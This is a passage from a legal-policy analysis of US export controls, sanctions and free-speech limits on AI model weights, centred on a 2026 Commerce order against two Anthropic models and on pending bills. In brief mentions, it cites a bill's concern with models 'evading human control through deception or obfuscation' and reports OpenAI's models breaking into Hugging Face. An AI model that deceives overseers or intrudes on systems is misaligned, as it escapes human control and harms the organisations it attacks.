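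On the narrow reading, Anthropic could have kept both models online for customers and only barred its foreign engineers from accessing the weights. It would also have needed licences to copy the weights to more servers abroad. This would have been much less disruptive but still strange, because a control on weights could lock out some of the researchers best placed to fix the flaw, as Rozenshtein points out. To act on this reading, Anthropic would have had to risk prosecution on an untested argument, after the government had spent the day telling it to switch the models off.

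Mayer Brown also questions whether Commerce identified a controlled item. BIS's 2025 list entry had covered weights, but the letter named whole models. A company can read "the model" as the weights, the weights and the software that runs them, or the service customers see. Commerce also did not say which item the models were supposed to be technology for.

### The questions from Congress and the lawsuit

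Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), their published letter, contains 12 questions that cover most of the order's weak points. The members asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding and the technical tests behind it. They asked whether Commerce had followed the § 4817 process before treating the models as an emerging technology and, if not, what authority it had to skip that process. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to end the restriction.

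The members requested a reply by 26 June, which was also the day of the partial relief. Kessler answered some of their questions in his public testimony. He confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said which office assessed models, but did not describe the tests or the standard the models had failed. At the same hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

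Legion LegalTech, a US customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June, asking the judge to cancel the order and signalling that it would seek an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) adds that Legion relied on its contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and other law.

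The case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, ended without a ruling on those arguments. Legion dropped it after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court has decided that question, or whether a letter under § 744.22(b) can cover every foreign person.

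The same thing could easily happen again. A developer that receives a letter loses customers every day, so it has good reason to negotiate, and Commerce can withdraw the letter before a judge rules. A court is more likely to rule if Commerce keeps an order in force for months or tries to penalise someone for breaching one.

### Pressure on other developers

On the day of the partial relief, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The government had asked for the limited release, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI described it as a short-term step. Commerce thus got much the same result from OpenAI by request as it had from Anthropic by order.

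No similar letter to another model developer had become public by early December 2026. The government keeps such letters private, so this is only weak evidence that Commerce has sent none. The possibility of receiving one may still influence developers. An executive order from early June had created a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. When a member of the House asked how Commerce could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". McGuire expected other developers to be wondering whether they would receive a letter as soon as somebody found a flaw in one of their models.

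Letters about chips have often led to general rules, but the June order has not led to one on models. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule on remote access to advanced chips and invited comments for 60 days, but that rule added no control on models.

### What a letter about weights could do

BIS would have a much stronger case if it used a letter to stop a company from sending a file of unpublished weights to a particular recipient. Sending the file abroad is an export, so the argument about hosted access would not apply. If the recipient were the mapping company in Chengdu, BIS could also point to a specific transaction and a specific Chinese intelligence body. The main remaining doubt would be whether weights count as technology or software.

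A letter could also close the largest gap in the military rules, though only for one company at a time. The developer that planned to send EAR99 weights to a Chinese university's torpedo project needed no licence under the general terms of § 744.21. But BIS could impose a licence requirement by writing to the developer under paragraph (b) of that section, and would probably refuse the licence.

BIS can do this only if it learns of the deal in time. A developer that believes it needs no licence will not apply for one, and customs officers do not inspect uploads. If BIS finds out a week late, a letter can stop the developer from sending the next version of the model but cannot recover the copy the laboratory already has. A letter to the developer also imposes no duty on the laboratory, though the laboratory's later transfers may break other rules.

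BIS would also have to describe the weights carefully. The June order identified two models by name. If a developer fine-tuned one of them and renamed it, the developer could argue that the order did not cover the new weights. A description that included modified versions would avoid this, but it would need a limit, since developers often build a series of later products from one model.

An open release would be the hardest case. McGuire said that if the government took its own reasoning in June seriously, he did not see how it could permit an open-weight model as capable as Mythos. If BIS wrote to a developer the day before such a release and required a licence for every foreign recipient, the letter would be valid when it arrived because the weights would still be unpublished. The developer could answer that posting the weights on a public website takes them outside the EAR, and that §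 734.7 has no exception for items named in a letter. BIS could reply that the posting is itself an unlicensed transfer to foreign recipients, so the developer may not use it to escape the licence requirement.

The developer has the stronger argument on the text, provided it makes the weights public in a single step. If it first copied them to a server in Ireland to prepare for the launch, it would breach the letter by exporting unpublished weights.

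## Sanctions powers and free-speech limits

The export rules leave two large gaps. A US company can usually send EAR99 weights to an ordinary Chinese army unit without a licence, and anyone, including that unit, can download weights that a developer has published. The President's emergency economic powers could close most of the first gap. They would probably not close the second, because Congress exempted "informational materials" from them and because the First Amendment limits every federal power over publication.

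### What emergency powers add

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis of most US sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, the President can use the Act to freeze property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, or to forbid dealings in it, including exports. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most of the resulting programmes.

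A Chinese army unit that contracts to buy a copy of a closed model arguably has an interest in that copy, so the President could forbid the sale. The government would not need a control-list entry or a decision on whether weights are technology or software. It might not have to prove knowledge either, since civil liability under OFAC's programmes is generally strict. A developer that sells to a sanctioned body through a front company can owe a penalty even if the front company deceived it, though a criminal conviction requires wilfulness.

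The main sanctions on Chinese military companies do not go nearly this far. Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies bars Americans from trading those companies' securities, but not from selling them software. A US company could be forbidden to buy shares in a Chinese arms maker but allowed, under the same sanctions, to send it weights. A separate Treasury rule, in effect since January 2025, bars some US investment in Chinese companies that develop AI for military use. The President could order broader sanctions, so their current scope is a policy choice.

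Treasury has already used IEEPA to restrict cloud services. In June 2024 it barred US persons from supplying anyone in Russia with cloud-based services for business management software or for design and manufacturing software. The ban took effect that September. Because it covers the service itself, it applies whether or not any software crosses a border. The EAR probably do not reach a user in Shanghai who sends questions to a model in Virginia, but a similar order on AI models could.

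Commerce cannot simply borrow this approach. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the EAR rest on a different statute, so OFAC's reading of "transaction" does little to show that remote access is a "release" of technology. OFAC also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. It could put a Chinese laboratory on a sanctions list, but it has no established way to tell one US developer privately that its model now needs a licence.

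### Whether weights are informational materials

The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and widened in 1994, is the limit on IEEPA that matters most for weights. It bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials in any format. Its non-exhaustive list of examples includes publications, films, photographs, artworks and CD-ROMs.

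A file of weights is information in the ordinary sense, and the amendment applies regardless of format, which supports the argument that weights are protected. But most of the listed examples are things that people read, look at or listen to, whereas people acquire weights to run them. The inclusion of CD-ROMs doesn't clearly support either side, since a CD-ROM can hold an encyclopaedia or a program.

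OFAC reads the exemption narrowly. Its regulations generally exclude material that was not fully created at the time of the transaction, so a finished model might qualify but a promise to fine-tune one for a customer would not. Several programmes, including the one on Iran, also deny the exemption to exports of software subject to the EAR. Closed weights are subject to the EAR, but BIS classified them as technology, so the government might have to contradict that classification and call them software to deny them the exemption on this ground. Published weights are outside the EAR and have a better claim to the exemption.

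The amendment has an exception for exports controlled under parts of an older export statute. Congress repealed those parts when it passed ECRA in 2018. The government would argue that ECRA's controls have replaced them. That argument might help it with closed weights but not with published ones.

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, expects this exemption to obstruct an attempt to ban a free model file under IEEPA, and notes that courts relied on it when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Those rulings offer publishers of weights only limited help, because the judges were concerned with the videos and messages that users exchanged and did not hold that the app's own code was informational material. They were also preliminary rulings by trial courts, and the appeals ended without a decision after President Biden withdrew the TikTok order.

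IEEPA's exemption for informational materials could also matter in an export case. It does not limit ECRA in general, but § 4817, one of the two grounds for the June order, excludes technology that the exemption covers. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the order, raised the informational-materials argument in its complaint, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. Legion dropped the case before any judge considered the argument.

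### The supply-chain order and the arms rules

Executive Order 13873, issued in 2019 under IEEPA, lets Commerce block transactions in information and communications technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary. Commerce used it in 2024 to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in the United States. It could try a similar ban on a Chinese AI service. But the order protects American networks from foreign products, so it is not suited to keeping an American model from a foreign army.

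The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) fit a small class of models better. They control items on the US Munitions List and the software and technical data directly related to those items. If a US developer trained a model to guide a torpedo, ITAR would probably cover its weights. The developer would then need State's approval to send them to almost any foreign recipient, and State's policy is to refuse such exports to China. The government would not have to prove what the recipient planned to do.

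Under the ITAR, an item's intended use after export does not by itself determine whether it is controlled. The Chinese university laboratory's request for a general-purpose model for its torpedo project would therefore not bring that model under the ITAR.

Publishing is also riskier under the ITAR. State's definition of the "public domain" lists channels such as bookshops, libraries and open conferences but has no general entry for websites. In a dispute over gun files that began in 2013, State argued that posting technical data online could require its approval. A developer with a torpedo-guidance model could not safely assume that uploading the model would end the government's control over it.

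### Sanctions on a foreign developer

In July 2026 US officials threatened to use these powers against Chinese AI companies. On 22 July, the day the White House accused Moonshot AI of copying an American model and using restricted chips, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Two days later, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese companies. Moonshot had said it would publish the weights of Kimi K3, the model the accusation concerned, on 27 July.

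Of the two measures Bessent named, the Entity List restricts what others may send to a company, while blocking sanctions, the strongest kind OFAC uses, freeze a company's property in the United States and forbid US persons to deal with the company.

| Activity | If BIS puts the developer on the Entity List | If Treasury blocks the developer |
|---|---|---|
| A US company sells it chips or unpublished weights | Needs a licence, if the entry covers the item | Forbidden without Treasury's permission |
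| A US business pays to use its hosted model | Not restricted by the listing | Forbidden without Treasury's permission |
| A US user downloads its published weights for free | Not restricted | Disputed, with the Berman Amendment as a defence |
| A US user shares a copy downloaded earlier | Not restricted | Probably allowed, if the developer is not involved |
| A foreign army runs a copy it already has | No practical effect | No practical effect |

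The closest precedent for the disputed cases concerns Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum network that hid the source of cryptocurrency payments. OFAC sanctioned it in 2022 but told Americans they could still copy, publish and teach its open-source code. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Treasury could not block the programs that nobody could alter or control, because they were not anyone's property.

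Published weights resemble those programs in that the developer cannot recall or switch off the copies. But developers often release weights under a licence and may claim copyright in them, which gives Treasury an ownership interest to point to. Sanctions could still limit a model's distribution considerably, although copies on other people's machines would keep working. A US website that hosts the developer's account would probably have to close it, and American cloud companies could not sell the model under a commercial agreement with the developer.

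The administration's next major measure was the remote-access rule of November 2026. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed it, which is unusual for a Commerce regulation. Besides the licence requirements for chips, overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China and Russia must identify their end users, according to Tang (2026) in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The rule makes it harder to train the next Chinese model on American chips but does not address weights already published. It is unclear whether either of the designations Bessent threatened was ever made.

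Stout, who opposes export controls on open models, argues that the government's case against Moonshot concerned fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips, and that its remedies should target those. This argument is persuasive for Kimi K3, whose weights were never an American export. It is less persuasive for a model that a US developer might publish and a foreign military badly wants. Once that model is published, copying it is lawful, and the government can act only before the release.

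### What the encryption cases decided

If BIS amended the EAR to keep some posted weights under control, as it did with gun files, a developer would need permission to publish them. Two cases from the 1990s concern nearly the same kind of rule. At the time, the government treated strong encryption software as a sensitive export and posting it online as exporting it.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle. In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 in his favour. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, so the export licence requirement restrained speech before publication. It found the licensing system unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, applications could remain undecided indefinitely, and applicants had no adequate route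 to a court. It stressed that it was not holding that all software is expressive, and it did not rule on object code.

*Bernstein* does not bind any court today. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, the rehearing never took place, and a trial judge later dismissed what remained. A biography of Bernstein's lead lawyer, Cindy Cohn, in *The Past and Future of the Internet* (Boyle, 2019) calls the case a "successful First Amendment challenge". It succeeded in that the government retreated, but lawyers can cite the appeal opinion only for its reasoning.

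*Junger v. Daley* has more legal force, although it decided less. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. It also said that code's ability to make a computer do something affects how strictly a judge should review a regulation. The court pointed to intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that a rule furthers an important interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. It did not decide whether the encryption controls met that standard, and sent the case back to the trial court because the rules had changed.

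*Junger* binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, but only on source code. Neither case involved anything like model weights, and neither produced an appellate ruling that binds courts in California, where many of the leading laboratories are.

In a third case, decided in 2001, the Second Circuit upheld an order against a website that had posted DeCSS, a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but allowed the restriction because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed to a reader. The government would probably rely on that reasoning in a case about model weights.

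### Speech or machinery

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the encryption cases do not apply to model weights because humans use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for machines. A programmer can learn how Snuffle works by reading its source code, but nobody learns much from reading billions of decimal numbers.

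Researchers do study weights, though, using software as an astronomer uses a telescope, and they publish what they find about how models represent concepts. This weakens the claim that weights communicate nothing. But most people who download a model want to run it, and the research doesn't show that they are taking part in an exchange of ideas.

A Lawfare essay offers a different argument, which does not depend on anyone reading the weights. It contends that large language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to be "pure speech". On that view, strict scrutiny would apply, and the government would have to show that its rule was the narrowest way to serve a compelling interest. The essay concedes that its claim is contestable. The argument also seems too broad, since it could extend to a model trained on radar returns to steer a missile, which is made in much the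 same way as a language model but has little to do with expression.

Restricting model weights can burden speech even if the weights are only a tool, just as restricting printing presses would. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* treats AI regulation as a possible burden on tools for expression or on people's right to receive information, and predicts that courts will often apply intermediate scrutiny. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) places more emphasis on the right to receive information and on developers' editorial control over what their models produce. The right to receive information matters particularly for Chinese models because a foreign company abroad generally has no First Amendment rights, but its American readers do. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist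 propaganda only to Americans who asked for it.

The tool theory looks the most likely to succeed. It explains why a total ban on open models would raise a serious constitutional problem, without giving every file of parameters the same protection as a pamphlet. It would also leave the government room to act. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a statute forcing TikTok's sale or closure, assuming that the First Amendment applied and using intermediate scrutiny. But Congress had passed that statute specifically to force the sale or closure, after its own investigation. Thorlin (2026) thinks, in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, that the Court's rulings leave the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

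### A licence before publication

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules or orders that stop speech before it happens. When the government punishes speech after publication, the public can see what was said and a jury can judge it. Under a licensing system, an official can block publication by not acting on an application. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraints.

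That presumption is awkward to apply to model weights, because a penalty after publication cannot retrieve the copies. The government would argue that only prevention works. It made a similar argument in 1979 about a magazine article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. A trial judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed much of the same information.

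A licensing system for speech can be lawful if it has enough safeguards. The main authority is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. It requires the censor to grant the licence or go to court within a short, fixed period, and to prove that the film is unprotected. Any restraint before the judge rules must be brief, and the judge must rule promptly. Other cases require definite standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence merely because they dislike the speaker.

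BIS's ordinary licensing process would do badly by these measures. Officials are supposed to resolve an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, but the President has no deadline, which was one of the faults the *Bernstein* panel found. ECRA also rules out the usual kind of lawsuit against an agency, and the "unacceptable risk" test for "is informed" letters is undefined. These features may be lawful when applied to machine tools, but they could invalidate a rule that required developers to get permission before publishing weights, if a court treated publication as speech.

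Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any regime that licenses weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is uncertain whether weights are speech. The government would then not have to win the argument about speech to keep its licensing system. Without the protections, the system would probably fail if courts decided that weights were speech, perhaps during an emergency. Including them would waste some time and money if courts decided that weights were merely functional.

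Drawn from *Freedman* and the later cases, a minimum set of safeguards for weights would be:

1. a written standard that identifies the dangerous capability or recipient, with reasons for every refusal;
2. a fixed deadline of weeks for the agency's decision;
3. a duty on the government to go to court if it wants to stop the transfer or release after that;
4. a prompt ruling by a judge, who could examine secret evidence in private;
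5. the burden of proof on the government throughout.

#### A private transfer of closed weights

Suppose the developer applies to send closed weights to the mapping company in Chengdu, and US intelligence indicates that the company will install them at the Intelligence Bureau. The safeguards are easy to satisfy here because the government can name the recipient and the feared use, and a judge can review the intelligence without disclosing it. The developer loses the sale or waits a few weeks for it, but can still say or publish what it likes about the model.

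The Constitution probably doesn't require all of these steps for such a transfer. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), which involved missile technology for a French company, the Ninth Circuit held that the arms-export law, read narrowly, did not violate the First Amendment. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice and training to designated terrorist groups, and emphasised that people could still speak independently. A sale to a particular army bureau looks much more like help to a chosen recipient than independent speech. In a 2002 case about permits for events in Chicago's parks, the Court also held that a licensing rule that doesn't depend on the content of speech does not need the full *Freedman* procedures.

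So in this case the safeguards are mostly a precaution, and they carry a risk of their own. If the developer could proceed once an overworked agency missed its deadline, a clerical failure could give the Bureau permanent access to the weights. The film censors in *Freedman* faced the same rule, but a cinema could later stop showing a film.

#### A public release

If the developer instead wants to post the same weights for everyone, the government can no longer object to a particular buyer. Some foreign military will almost certainly download the file, but that is true of any useful publication, including textbooks on radar. To satisfy a written standard, the government would have to show what the model lets an army do that it could not already do, and the judge would have to assess tests of its hacking or weapons-design abilities that experts dispute.

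The availability of other models would be central. Uren cites a July report by the UK's AI Security Institute that put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. If an equally capable Chinese model is already online, blocking an American one protects very little. If the American model is well ahead, an order might keep its abilities from foreign armies for some months. That could be valuable, but the temporary benefit has to justify a restraint on every lawful user, including those who defend against attacks. Uren reports that after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with a Chinese open-weight model because the safeguards on leading closed models had blocked the work. CDT (2024), a digital-rights group, also expects a wide variety of benefits from open models, by analogy with open-source software.

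A judge might still grant a short delay for testing, especially if the developer itself had found a dangerous capability. An indefinite ban would be much harder to defend. The June order on Anthropic's models had no end date, no published evidence and no standard for lifting it. If Commerce had used the order to stop a public release, it would have failed nearly every item on the list.

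## Proposals for a power written for weights

If a US company plans to send EAR99 weights to a Chinese laboratory that designs torpedoes, BIS can usually stop it only by finding out in time and writing to the company. Members of Congress have introduced several bills that would give the government more power over AI models, and researchers and developers have also made proposals. Many of these would do little about sales of weights to a foreign military, because they concern chips or domestic model releases.

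### Copies, access or both

The narrowest option is to control copies of the weights. A copy is permanent, and whoever holds it can remove the model's safeguards, train it further in secret and pass it on. Developers of closed models seldom give copies to outsiders, so BIS would have fairly few applications to decide. But an army unit that could not get a copy could still use the model through a hosted service.

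Controlling access as well would cover that account, but it would be much more disruptive, as Anthropic's worldwide shutdown of two models in June showed. Access is also less dangerous than a copy, since a developer can watch how customers use a hosted model and close their accounts. A drafter might therefore control only the kinds of access that come close to handing over the model, such as querying at the scale distillation needs or a private installation for one customer. One House bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), addresses distillation and similar methods, with the stated aim of stopping foreign adversaries from extracting key technical features of closed American models.

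Whichever option the drafter chooses, the law should explicitly name weights. If it covered only "technology" or "software", developers could argue that weights are neither.

### How to choose the models

A threshold based on training operations, like the one in ECCN 4E091, is easy to apply because the developer can estimate the figure before training starts and nobody has to agree on what the model can do. But the number of operations doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold get stronger every year. A small model built to pick out ships in radar images might also be far below any threshold and still be very useful to a navy.

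Testing what a model can do is closer to the purpose of the control, but a test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. The results may also come just before release, when a delay hurts the developer most. Experts can also disagree about what a result means, as they did over Fable's safeguards.

The government could instead name particular models, as Commerce did in June. This is quick and makes clear to the developer which product the order covers. But it also lets officials restrict one company's model but not a rival's equally capable one, and a named model may have a dozen modified versions within weeks.

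These methods work better together. The government could use a threshold to choose which models to test, use the tests to decide which models need a licence, and publish the names of those models so that exporters and cloud companies know which ones are controlled. Drafters would still have to decide what to test for. Most proposals concentrate on hacking and weapons of mass destruction. But armies also want models for repairing engines, planning supplies and translating documents, as ordinary companies do. No test of a model can distinguish between these customers, so for those uses the law needs a rule about the recipient.

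### Published weights and weights made abroad

If a new power excluded published weights, a developer could avoid it by posting the file publicly. Few companies would give away an expensive model just to escape a licence, so this loophole matters less for closed models. For developers that intend to publish anyway, the exclusion would mean the power didn't apply to them. Including published weights would let the government act before a release, but requiring a licence to publish raises constitutional problems, and it would do nothing about files already online.

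A statute that leaves out foreign-made weights would be simpler and would avoid a dispute with allies, but a foreign army could then turn to a French or Chinese model of similar quality. BIS's 2025 rule covered some foreign weights based on the chips used to train them, but it would have been hard to enforce. A statute could instead regulate Americans who work on or supply foreign models. That would be much easier to enforce, but it would not bind a foreign developer that employs no Americans.

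### What the government must prove, and to whom

Violations of a list entry are the easiest for the government to prove, but a list entry makes every civilian customer in the controlled destinations wait for a licence. A military end-use rule spares civilian customers but requires proof of what the sender knew. BIS could extend § 744.21 to EAR99 weights bound for China without a new law, as it proposed in 2024, and the sale to the torpedo laboratory would then need a licence. This would be the smallest change that fixes the problem, though the sender's knowledge would still be difficult to prove.

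The law could reduce that difficulty by requiring developers to check their customers. Before handing over a copy, a developer would have to find out who owns the recipient, get a signed statement of the intended use and keep both on file. The government could then penalise a developer for failing to check, without proving what it knew about any military user. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole* (2026) describes a similar bill before Congress, which would require cloud companies to verify the identity of users who rent advanced chips. Such checks suit weights because copies go to few customers and each sale is large, but they do not stop a front company with convincing papers.

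The remaining choice is how much process a developer gets. Vagle argues for building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, which suggests written standards, deadlines and review by a judge. Officials will object that intelligence about a foreign army is often secret and that a file takes minutes to send. An order would meet most of that objection if it took effect at once and expired after a few weeks unless a judge extended it after seeing the evidence in private. For a private sale, the judge could keep the transfer on hold while deciding, because a developer can recover from a delay but the government can't get the weights back once they are sent.

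### The ENFORCE Act

The *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024), or ENFORCE Act, is the bill closest to a power written for weights. Four House members from both parties introduced it in May 2024. Its chief sponsor, Michael McCaul, said BIS "lacks the clear legal authority to control the export of AI systems", according to WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*. BIS listed weights eight months later without the bill, so McCaul may have been too pessimistic about closed weights, but the bill would have done more than remove doubt about BIS's authority.

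As introduced, it defined an "artificial intelligence system" to include model weights and any associated numerical parameters. The new powers applied to "covered" systems, meaning those that perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to US national security and foreign policy. The bill gave three examples:

- making it substantially easier to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
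- enabling offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets;
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

A system also counted if someone could foreseeably modify it to do these things, or if it resembled models in which such abilities had emerged unexpectedly. This definition was interim, and Commerce had a year to write a permanent one after consulting the departments of State, Defense and Energy.

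The definition ignored any safeguards the developer had added. That makes sense for a copy of the weights, since the recipient can train the safeguards away, but less sense for a hosted model, whose users can get around safeguards only by finding a flaw, which the developer can then fix.

Cremean objects that the phrase about foreseeable modification is too broad and could catch AI applications with no relevance to national security. The criticism is fair, because someone could probably adapt almost any strong general model for hacking. The practical effect would have depended on how the government used the power, since a model could be "covered" without needing a licence. The power could also have covered too little, which is just as real a problem for this subject. Help with torpedo design is not among the examples, and a model that was excellent at engineering but poor at hacking might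 not have been covered.

The bill let the President require US persons, wherever they were, to get a licence to export, reexport or transfer a covered system, "including items that are not subject to control under this subchapter". The President could also require them to get a licence for any activity that might support the development, use or operation of a covered system, or the performance of services relating to one.

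The bill imposed no restriction itself, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) notes that BIS would not have had to use the authority. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China* argues that the bill merely resolved that BIS's authority extends to the weights of covered systems, but this understates the bill, which also covered services relating to those systems. An American company that runs a covered model for a customer in Shanghai performs such a service, so the President could have required a licence for hosted access. The two US engineers who help the Chinese laboratory apply a model to its torpedo would also have needed a licence if the model was covered and the President had imposed a requirement on such help. Because the power applied to US persons wherever they were, it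 could also have applied to an American in Paris working on French weights.

The bill had no exception for published weights. Together with the language on items not otherwise subject to control, this omission could have let the President require a licence before an American developer posted a model. IEEPA's exemption for informational materials refers to a repealed export statute. The bill would have replaced that reference with one to ECRA's licensing provision, so a publisher of weights that needed an ECRA licence could no longer have relied on the exemption.

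The bill set no deadline for deciding applications and no standard of proof, and it provided no way to challenge a decision in court. Requiring a licence to publish weights under this bill would probably have met the same objections as the encryption rules did in the 1990s.

According to LegiScan's *US HB8315*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

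Congress can also require BIS to impose a control instead of leaving the decision to officials. A Senate bill, *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports* (U.S. Congress), often called the AI OVERWATCH Act, would require BIS to demand licences for certain advanced chips. A similar requirement for weights would prevent an administration from dropping the control by press release, as happened to the Diffusion Rule. But it would also write into law a description of models that might be out of date within a year.

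### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed a bill on remote access on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) contains the text and the debate. The bill would add "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so Commerce could license it and penalise unlicensed access. The term covers a foreign person's access, through the internet or another network, to an item under US jurisdiction that is physically somewhere else. Commerce would first have to determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

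Supporters talked mainly about chips. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, said, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." But the bill's text isn't limited to chips, and its reference to "use of the item" suggests that it would probably let Commerce regulate hosted models. A developer could argue that someone who sends questions to a model has access to its answers and not to its weights, but the bill plainly covers customers who rent chips over the internet, and they never touch the chips either.

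The bill's printed text covers any "foreign person", which is much broader than what Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House. He said the definition covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The text does not require the person to be abroad, so a Canadian engineer in San Francisco who works on weights stored in Virginia could need a licence if Commerce wrote a rule requiring one.

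The bill also covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". These words describe the foreign user's access, although the sponsors presumably had the provider in mind. If a court applied them to the provider, Commerce could write a rule making a cloud company liable for carelessly serving a military customer. Most end-use rules set a higher standard, requiring awareness of a high probability of the prohibited use. The bill expressly leaves the standard for criminal liability unchanged.

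The bill imposes few procedural requirements. Commerce must keep one committee in each chamber informed about a planned rule, including the risk it addresses and its likely economic effect, but the committees cannot veto it. The bill adds no public comment or court review.

FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement of the bill, says that under it foreign adversaries "can no longer reach" technology they are barred from acquiring physically. The bill would not achieve that alone, because it names no product or country and Commerce would still have to write the rules. It would also be strange to forbid an ordinary Chinese army unit to rent a model when a US company may lawfully send that unit the model's EAR99 weights. The bill therefore makes most sense together with a new list entry or a wider military end-use rule.

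BIS's November 2026 rule on data centres is only a partial substitute for the bill, because it does not cover remote use of chips or models that stay in the United States.

The Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act, which David McCormick introduced in December 2025, was still in the Banking Committee in June 2026, according to WTFVote. Like every other bill of the present Congress, it will lapse if it has not become law by 3 January 2027. Sponsors of stalled export bills often try to attach them to the annual defence authorization bill, but that route is unreliable. In 2025 the Senate included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips, in its version of the defence bill, but the final law left it out.

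### Bills about release at home

Several of the bills that drew most attention in 2026 regulate what developers do in the United States. Representative Josh Gottheimer announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful models to give the National Security Agency full access before release. The agency would evaluate whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. In June, Gottheimer had complained that the White House's arrangement for sharing models with the government "lacks real teeth" because it was voluntary (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). The executive order that created the arrangement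 rules out compulsory licensing, so the bill conflicts with the administration's policy.

A review like this could help export officials by showing them what a model can do before anyone outside the company has a copy. It is still a poor substitute for an export control, because it covers only the model, and the danger in a private sale comes from the buyer. A model that did badly at hacking and biology could pass the agency's review and then be sold to a foreign navy.

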